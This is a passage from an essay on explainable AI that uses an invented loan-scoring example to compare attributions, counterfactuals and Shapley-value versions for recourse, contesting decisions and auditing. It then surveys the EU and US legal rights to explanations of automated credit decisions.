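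They also don't test understanding, because people may believe they have understood an explanation when they haven't. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of explanations that language models write for XAI charts, likewise measures perceived understanding and trust. A test of actual understanding would need questions with right answers, such as whether a given feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. XstrAI's lay readers might do badly on that question, since even a language model could not reliably recover the answer from the texts written for them.

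## What the explanation is used for

A patient may understand which features raised her predicted risk and still be unable to use the explanation for her purpose. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) compares the needs of a regulator, a physician and a developer. The regulator wants to know whether a protected attribute such as race unduly affects hiring decisions. The physician wants to check that a clinical model doesn't rely on features with no biological relevance. The developer wants a list of the features a model uses so that she can remove the rest. Haufe and colleagues conclude that no single explanation can meet all three needs.

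| Purpose | Information needed | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in a model | Where the model errs and what causes the errors | Error rates for different groups, and tests that alter a suspect input |
| Deciding whether to rely on an output | How likely this output is to be wrong | The model's record on similar cases, and evidence the user can check |
| Recourse | Feasible changes that would alter a future decision | Counterfactuals limited to things the person can change |
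| Contesting a decision | Grounds for calling a past decision wrong | The person's record, and counterfactuals about features the decision should not depend on |
| Learning about the world | How quantities are related outside the model | Analysis of the data, and experiments |

### Changing the next decision

The refused applicant has 50 points and needs 70. If she wants recourse, any of these changes would be enough:

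| Change | Points gained | New score |
|---|---|---|
| €2,000 more income a month | 20 | 70 |
| Both missed payments off her record | 30 | 80 |
| One missed payment off her record and €500 more income a month | 15 + 5 = 20 | 70 |

The attribution that compares her with the average applicant ranks missed payments first, at −15, but she can only wait for the formula to stop counting them, which it does once they are more than a year old. If she missed the payments ten months and four months ago, the older one will stop counting in two months. She will then have 65 points and need €500 more in monthly income to pass. In eight months neither will count, and her present income will be enough to pass if she misses no more payments. This timetable is more useful to her than a ranking of features, but the bank has to look up the dates, which are not among the model's inputs.

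The size of an attribution doesn't show how big a change she needs either. Income gets −10 because she earns €1,000 less than average, but earning the average would bring her only to 60.

Counterfactual explanations suit recourse better, provided they describe changes the person can make. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) give the example of a rejected job applicant who can act on learning that one more internship would have got her an interview, but not on learning that being three years younger would have. Programs usually search for the smallest change that reverses the decision, so someone has to define "smallest". A nurse who can go from part-time to full-time work may realistically be able to earn an extra €2,000 a month, while a pensioner would find it easier to wait eight months.

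A counterfactual also doesn't show how to make the change. If the applicant had to move to another city to earn €2,000 more, she would lose the points for her years at her address and reach only 60. Karimi and colleagues therefore proposed searching for the easiest action that would work, using a causal model of how the features affect one another. However, Haufe and colleagues point out that this generally requires perfect knowledge of those causal relations, which people rarely have.

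Changing a model's output may also leave the outcome it predicts unchanged. If a disease causes a symptom, treating the symptom could lower a patient's predicted risk without curing the disease. A loan applicant benefits from approval itself, but a lower predicted risk doesn't help a patient unless her health also improves.

### Getting the past decision changed

An applicant who seeks recourse accepts the refusal, but one who wants to contest it needs grounds for calling it wrong. For Huang and Grote, these grounds need only show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. They also stress that contesting is adversarial, because an institution that could lose trust or become liable may not want its errors found.

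Contesting a decision calls for different counterfactuals than seeking recourse does. A program that recommends recourse should ignore race, sex and age, because people can't easily change them, but someone who suspects discrimination needs to test exactly these features. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model would have hired Kenji if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. An employer could truthfully tell him only about the extra year, which may be the smaller change, but only the counterfactual about race gives him grounds to contest the decision.

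One counterfactual per feature may not be enough to rule out discrimination. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With two yes-or-no features there are three combinations of changes to test, and with five there are 31.

Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to contest a decision successfully. Kyle Behm applied for low-skill service jobs, and an algorithm assessed his applications partly on a personality test. To contest his rejections, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his bipolar disorder had lowered the result and that the disorder didn't affect his work. Reports from his previous jobs supported the last point, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have no such reports.

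A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as at high risk of chronic fatigue because of his diet. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, so his problem is too much iron. The explanation that he would not be at high risk if he weren't vegan helps him contest the prediction only if he knows that the pattern is based on low iron and that his thalassemia gives him too much.

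Some errors are easier to find without explaining the model. If the loan applicant's missed payments are a clerical error, a counterfactual about income won't help her find it, but she can spot it at once if the bank shows her the record. Huang and Grote likewise recommend asking people to confirm their data.

For other errors, they propose letting decision subjects test a limited number of counterfactuals of their choice, with help from a case worker. This would prevent the institution from choosing only the counterfactuals that suit it. The number is limited because outsiders might reconstruct the model or other people's data from many answers, but with a limit, someone with a good case could run out of tests before finding the evidence.

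### Two versions of the Shapley value

Someone who suspects discrimination may also ask how much a feature contributed to her score. Shapley values are a common way to answer, but their two main versions can disagree about whether a feature contributed anything. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that does not include i. |S| is the number of features in S, n is the total number of features, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is therefore how much the expected output changes when feature i also becomes known. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

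Calculating v(S) requires an assumption about the unknown features. The interventional version draws their values at random from the reference group, ignoring any connection with the known features. The conditional version draws them only from people who match the applicant on the known features.

To see the difference, suppose the loan formula also includes car value, with a weight of 0. Everyone's car is worth exactly five times their monthly income, and income and car value are independent of the other two features. The applicant's car is worth €10,000, and the average is €15,000.

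| What is known about the applicant | Expected score, interventional | Expected score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 85 |
| Income | 75 | 75 |
| Car value | 85 | 75 |
| Both | 75 | 75 |

Learning her income first lowers the expected score by 10 in both versions, and learning her car value after that changes nothing. If her car value comes first, it changes nothing in the interventional version. In the conditional version it lowers the expected score by 10, because it reveals her income. Averaging over the two orders gives these Shapley values:

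| Feature | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | −5 |
| Car value | 0 | −5 |

The values for missed payments and years at her address stay at −15 and −10, so both versions still add up to −35.

For recourse, the conditional version is misleading, because buying a more expensive car would not raise her score. A developer who wants to know which features the formula uses also needs the interventional version. If the unused feature were ethnicity instead of car value, and the model used neighbourhood, which closely tracks ethnicity, then ethnicity would have an interventional value of zero but a nonzero conditional value. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that crediting unused features in this way can help expose proxies, as in redlining. A nonzero conditional value isn't proof of discrimination, though, since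 car value, which is harmless, also got −5.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application. They say attributions should be true to the model in credit risk, for example, and true to the data in biological discovery. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) disputes these labels, arguing that conditional values are true to both. In the loan example, the −5 for car value does depend on the formula as well as the data, because it would be −10 if the formula gave 20 points per €1,000 of income. The same paper prefers interventional values in court and conditional ones in a hospital. Interventional values suit a court deciding whether a lender used a feature, but not one deciding whether the lender used a proxy for it.

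Others have recommended one version more generally. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum prefer interventional values for almost all uses, because conditional values do not separate association from causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values in risk management, because the interventional version tests the model on cases that never occur. In the loan example, the interventional version uses the score of someone with an income of €3,000 and a car worth €10,000, although no such person exists. The loan formula gives a sensible score for this case, but a more flexible model would have to extrapolate. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates that many of the tested points can lie well outside the training data.

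The conditional version avoids this problem but requires a good estimate of how the features are related. A compromise called manifold restriction keeps the interventional calculation but limits it to realistic combinations of features. Someone who receives "the Shapley values" of a decision needs to know which version was used, because the feature names and the total look the same in all of them.

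### What an attribution cannot show

Choosing the right version still doesn't tell the applicant what would happen if she earned a little more. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and co-authors, proves that for some questions of this kind, certain attribution methods can do no better than random guessing. The proof covers methods with two properties:

- They are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the reference group.
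- They are linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum of simpler functions come from the attributions for each function.

SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method based on Shapley values, has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients. The proof also requires that the model could have come from a moderately varied class of functions, a condition neural networks easily meet.

Two hypothetical lenders score people on income alone. In the reference group, half the people earn €1,000 a month and half earn €4,000.

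| Monthly income | €1,000 | €2,000 | €2,500 | €4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from lender A | 30 | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| Score from lender B | 30 | 50 | 40 | 90 |

The average score in the reference group is 60 at both lenders. Someone who earns €2,000 scores 50, so any complete method must give her income an attribution of −10 at both. But a raise of €500 would add 10 points to her score at lender A and subtract 10 at lender B. A rule that predicts the effect of the raise from the −10 alone must make the same prediction for both lenders, so it is wrong about at least one of them. If the method is also linear, the same problem arises in models that add up several such curves.

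The failure that the theorem describes can happen, but it doesn't happen with every model. If the applicant knows that the bank's formula is a weighted sum, she can recover the weight for income by dividing her attribution of −10 by the €1,000 difference. Without such knowledge, she can't tell from an attribution whether a small change would help. An attribution also can't establish whether a model depends on a spurious feature, such as a watermark that happens to appear on most training images of one class.

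Bilodeau and co-authors recommend instead defining the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly. To find out whether a raise would help, one can enter the higher income and read the score. To test the watermark's effect, one can remove it from 1,000 images and count how often the classification changes, which estimates the share of images affected with a margin of error of about three percentage points. These tests are simple but require access to the model, which a decision subject often lacks.

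### Learning about the world and finding faults

A model may need a feature that is unrelated to what it predicts, which is a problem for researchers who sometimes hope to learn about a disease or a market from the features a model uses. For example, a kitchen scale shows the weight of flour and bowl together, so a model that estimates the weight of the flour has to subtract the weight of the bowl. Suppose the average reading is 600 g and the average bowl weighs 200 g, so the average amount of flour is 400 g. If the reading is 700 g and the bowl weighs 300 g, there are also 400 g of flour. The interventional attributions are then +100 g for the reading and −100 g for the bowl, although the amount of flour is average and heavier bowls don't go with less flour.

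Statisticians call a feature like the bowl's weight a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects blood pressure but is equally common at every age. Because blood pressure also rises with age, a good model uses age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees a large attribution for age might conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease. Haufe and colleagues report that LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations can all give importance to suppressors. The weights of a linear model have the same problem, so using a fully interpretable model does not solve it.

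Haufe and colleagues therefore propose that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. In the flour example, the bowl's weight is not associated with the amount of flour. They consider this property necessary for diagnosing models as well as for scientific discovery, which seems too strong. A developer who deleted the bowl's weight because it lacks this association would ruin the estimates, so for her purpose the −100 is a useful warning.

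An auditor needs both kinds of information. If a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute, it may be treating groups differently, or it may be removing that attribute's influence from another feature, such as a test score. The attribution shows that the model uses the attribute but not which of these it is doing.

Explanations can help people find faults by giving them something to test. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Lapuschkin and colleagues in which explanation methods helped reveal that a model was using a watermark. For *Explainable AI* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. The participants needed to know how a system fails and misleads people as much as how it works. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had.

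### When explanations disagree

People who try several explanation methods on the same output often get conflicting answers. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the practitioners interviewed said they had encountered such conflicts in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them. The study also compared six post-hoc methods on four datasets and eight models, and the methods often disagreed.

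Some of these conflicts arise because the methods correctly answer different questions. One Shapley version gives car value 0 and the other gives it −5, and both are correct. A practitioner who knows which question she is asking can choose between them. If two methods are meant to answer the same question but disagree, she can sometimes find out which is right by running the model.

Explanations can also disagree because equally good models can use different features. Since everyone's car is worth five times their monthly income, the bank could replace 10 points per €1,000 of income with 2 points per €1,000 of car value. Every applicant would get the same score, but income would have no weight. A faithful ranking would put income above car value for the first formula and below it for the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims more generally that no ranking of strongly correlated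 features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

*Signal or noise?* compares neural networks trained on the same electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, with only the random starting point varied. All the networks performed well, but their attributions had an average correlation of only 0.52. This disagreement may not matter to a patient who wants to know why the hospital's network flagged her recording, because only that network produced the result. A researcher looking for signs of heart disease should be more worried, since another training run might have highlighted different parts of the signal.

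*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That would make the methods easier to use together, but agreement isn't evidence that they are right. Methods that all give weight to a suppressor will agree and still mislead a researcher.

### Deciding whether to rely on an output

A user who has to accept or reject advice needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. Explanations might help her notice bad advice, or they might simply make all advice more convincing. An overall score can hide the difference. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right about 80 of them:

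| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |

The user makes equally many right decisions in both conditions, but with explanations she misses 16 of the system's 20 mistakes instead of 10.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments published in 2021, in which people worked on three kinds of task with a system about as accurate as they were. The system's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. In some conditions of the experiments on apartment prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, showing people a simple model's weights also made them worse at correcting its large mistakes.

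Haufe and colleagues say that a growing number of studies find no link between giving people explanations and how well they perform with an AI system. But Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which explanations improved performance on a simple task, and one by Lage and colleagues in which they helped people verify a system's recommendation.

The results may be mixed because explanations differ in how easily users can check them against the case. A radiologist can look where an arrow on an X-ray points and see whether anything is there. A loan officer who learns that missed payments lowered a score by 15 points can confirm the missed payments, but not whether the applicant will repay the loan. The share of similar applicants who repaid may be more useful to him, although it doesn't explain the model.

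### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People can also misuse a correct explanation by drawing conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. They saw three explanations of why an applicant called Alex had scored 31 when he asked for a higher credit limit:

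- a feature attribution
- a counterfactual explanation
- an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve for each feature, which shows how Alex's score would change if that feature changed and the others stayed the same.

For each explanation, the interviewers asked which features had mattered most, whether a given feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single explanation could answer all four questions. Participants usually read each explanation correctly, but they rarely noticed when it did not contain the answer. Four of the nine inferred from the attribution what would happen if a feature increased, the same mistake that the two invented lenders illustrate. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones. By the same reasoning, the refused loan applicant would conclude from "€2,000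 more income" that income had hurt her most. All nine judged importance from the ICE curves, for example by their steepness.

Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes, even though the answers were now on the screen. Participants tended to stick with the explanation they liked best and treat the others as confirmation of it. A chatbot that answered questions with a more suitable explanation did not reliably help either, because it never told people why their earlier reasoning was wrong.

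Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells users why the current explanation can't answer their question, then gives them one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person saw either attributions or ICE curves, with no chatbot, a version that only pointed out the explanation's limits, or the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The right answer to six of these was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave that answer when it was right.

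| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot that points out limits | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Accuracy on the questions that had an answer rose from 67.6% to 80.4% for people who saw attributions and used the full chatbot. It would have fallen if they had improved overall simply by choosing "cannot tell" more often. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because people with a chatbot had to ask it at least ten questions and spent about six minutes longer on the study. The test also followed immediately, so it doesn't show whether the lesson lasts.

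A language model sorted the questions people typed and classified 77.5% as unanswerable from the explanation on the screen. Of these questions, people looking at attributions most often asked what the applicant could change to get a better score.

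## What the law requires for different recipients

Laws on automated decisions specify who gets an explanation and what it must contain, usually to suit a particular use. They don't always require a lender to tell a refused applicant what she could change. European Union law requires different information for a person affected by a decision, an organisation that uses an AI system and an authority that supervises it. American law requires lenders to give refused credit applicants a short list of reasons.

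### A refused phone contract

The facts of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) resemble the invented bank's refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, decided the case on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a contract costing €10 a month to a woman known in the case as CK because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough.

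CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. The company gave her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, nevertheless concluded that the company had done enough, although it had told CK nothing more. She went to court again, and this time the court appointed an expert to decide what the company had to disclose. The expert listed:

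- the data about CK that the company had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check this information, so the company was to add a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

The score that the company had sent CK indicated very good credit, but the refusal was based on a profile that rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. This mismatch was a good reason to check the profile. The Vienna court asked the CJEU what information the company had to give her.

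### The procedure and principles actually applied

The CJEU based what the explanation must contain on its purpose. It held that people need the explanation mainly so that they can express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. CK was therefore entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.

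The CJEU also compared translations of the word "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese words mean useful, the Romanian word means relevant, and the Spanish and Polish words mean important. The English and German words can also mean intelligible. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so an accurate explanation still falls short if the recipient can't understand it or if it covers only trivial points.

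A complex formula alone does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. But a company can't refuse to give an explanation because its system is complex. It must at least describe the procedure well enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. The CJEU added that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

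This standard combines a how-explanation, which describes the procedure and the data, with a why-explanation, a counterfactual stating how different data would have changed the result. The company also had to explain why the score it had sent CK differed from the profile that led to her refusal. But the CJEU did not require a justification, so the company did not have to show CK that socio-demographic data are a good guide to whether someone will pay a phone bill.

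A single counterfactual would probably not be enough. If the invented bank told the refused applicant only that an income of €4,000 would have got her the loan, she wouldn't learn that it had also used her missed payments and her years at her address. One counterfactual for each feature would tell her this. The bank could also print its formula with a sentence or two of explanation, since three multiplications are not a complex algorithm. A fully interpretable model therefore makes it easier for a bank to comply.

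The company had claimed secrecy. The CJEU held that a company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court if it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The CJEU also repeated that protecting secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

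This arrangement lets an examiner see more than the decision subject and stops the company from ruling on its own claim to secrecy. But it can be slow. The CJEU answered more than five years after the first Austrian court had ruled in CK's favour, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna.

### Three recipients in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems as products. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act calls the organisation that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. It entitles three kinds of recipient to different information.

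| Rule | Recipient | Information | Start date for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 | Authorities and certification bodies | Technical documentation for assessing whether the system complies | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 | Deployers | Instructions for interpreting the output and using it properly | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | People affected by a decision | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026 |

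Suppose the bank had bought its formula from a software company. Under Article 13, the company would have to give the bank instructions that state how accurate the score is and what its known limitations are. A loan officer might learn from them that the score predicts badly for people who have recently moved to the country. The refused applicant has no right to these instructions.

An authority would get the most detailed account. The technical documentation must describe the system's general logic and give the reasons for the main design choices, so an official could check why the system deducts 15 points for a missed payment. The amended Article 11, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets smaller companies provide this documentation in simplified form.

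Article 86 entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. It covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision. An explanation of the system's role in the decision is a how-explanation about the bank's procedure. The applicant could learn, for instance, whether the officer considered her file or just followed the score.

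The "main elements" of the decision are harder to classify, because they could be the facts that led to the refusal or the bank's reasons for thinking the refusal was correct. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. To do that, a person needs to know at least the facts that led to the refusal.

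### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 11 and 13, were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

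The right to an explanation in Article 86 was not postponed, so it has applied since the general start date of 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 86* places the right in Chapter IX, and the amended list of dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* contains no exception for that chapter.

The practical effect of Article 86 is less certain, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. A bank could argue that no credit scoring system is officially high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that lawmakers kept its original date when they changed others.

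If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, the amended Act covers its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this could exempt a private bank from Article 86 for as long as it keeps its old formula. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

Article 86 may also be unavailable to credit applicants, because it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that the Consumer Credit Directive does provide it, and that Article 86 therefore does not apply to credit scoring at all. Under the directive, consumers can get a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic, risks and effect on the decision. National laws implementing the directive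 must apply from 20 November 2026. However, "to the extent" could also mean that Article 86 still fills any gaps the directive leaves.

### American reasons for refusing credit

American law required lenders to explain credit refusals long before the current interest in AI. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

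The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary on this rule accepts several reference groups for selecting the reasons and suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender must name factors it actually scored, but it need not explain how or why they counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

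The lender must also give the true reason for a refusal when that reason looks strange. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. This why-explanation is brief but faithful, and doesn't include the steps of the calculation or a justification for using the factor.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for adverse decisions, such as denying credit. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so the circular may no longer be in force. The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which make no exception for complex models.

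This duty can be demanding under the hybrid model, in which a neural network can adjust the formula's score by up to 8 points. The man with 66 points from the formula fails only if the network adds fewer than 4. If the bank told him "Our network did not raise your score enough," he would learn little more than that his score was too low. To give him a specific reason, the bank would have to find out which card transactions had held his score down.

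### What the refused applicant would receive

Suppose the bank's program refused the applicant without human involvement. The wording below is an example, since none of these rules prescribes exact text.

| Rule | What the bank might tell her | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if she asks | "We add points for income and years at your address, subtract points for missed payments and refuse anyone below 70. You scored 50. With no missed payments you would have scored 80." | How and why |
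| Consumer Credit Directive, if she asks | The same, with the risks of automated scoring and its effect on the decision | How and why |
| AI Act, Article 86, if it applies | "A program scored your application and refused it automatically. The main elements were your income, missed payments and years at your address." | How, and possibly why |
| Regulation B, in the United States | "Missed payments, income, length of residence." | Why |

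The American list is the shortest, and she would not learn from it that she was 20 points short. Its contents would also depend on which reference group the bank chose, and she couldn't tell from the list which group that was.

The GDPR explanation would be more useful for planning her next application, but the CJEU's purpose was to help her contest the refusal. If a clerk entered the missed payments by mistake, she could find the error by using her separate GDPR right to see the data the bank holds about her. If the data are correct and she thinks the formula is unfair, she still would not know why the bank deducts 15 points for a missed payment.

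### Whether the law should ask for justification

This gap is central to a dispute among legal scholars. Górski argues that technical explanations often give consumers too little information, such as a statement that the lender used an AI system, or too much, such as formulas and weights with no clear connection to their situation. A lender can then formally comply with the law without helping anyone, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

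Górski's alternative distinguishes how someone reaches a conclusion from how they defend it. A judge may first reach a view by intuition, but an appeal court examines the reasons in the written judgment. Górski argues that a lender should likewise defend a refusal with reasons based on legal, procedural and social norms. He considers this a better standard than an account of the system's internal logic, although the right he proposes would include both a technical explanation and a legal justification.

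The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess applicants using relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The information must also be necessary and proportionate. An applicant could ask the bank to show that how long she has lived at her address meets this test, and the bank could not show this by explaining its formula, however detailed the explanation.

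The main objection is that people can't properly contest reasons that played no part in the decision. If CK had challenged the equal weighting that the company described, she might have been disputing a calculation that had nothing to do with her refusal. The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" rules out such an explanation.

The hypothetical bank's statement that repayments would take 45% of the applicant's income has the same fault. If she proved that the true figure was 30%, she would refute the bank's reason, but her score would still be 50.

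The comparison with judges also fails when the reasons are rejected. An appeal court that rejects a judge's reasons usually sends the case back to be decided again or replaces the decision itself. When an applicant refutes a justification that a bank added afterwards and the model didn't use, the bank can rerun the model and get the same result. Refuting it would give her a real chance only if the bank had to decide again on the stated reasons and ignore the score.

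The objection is a convincing argument against replacing faithful reasons with justifications, but it does not show that faithful reasons are enough. The applicant first needs to know that her years at her address lowered her score compared with the average applicant. She can then ask the bank to justify using that factor. Under the AI Act, authorities will receive the rationale for such a design choice in the technical documentation, but she will not, so she may have to persuade an authority to examine it for her.
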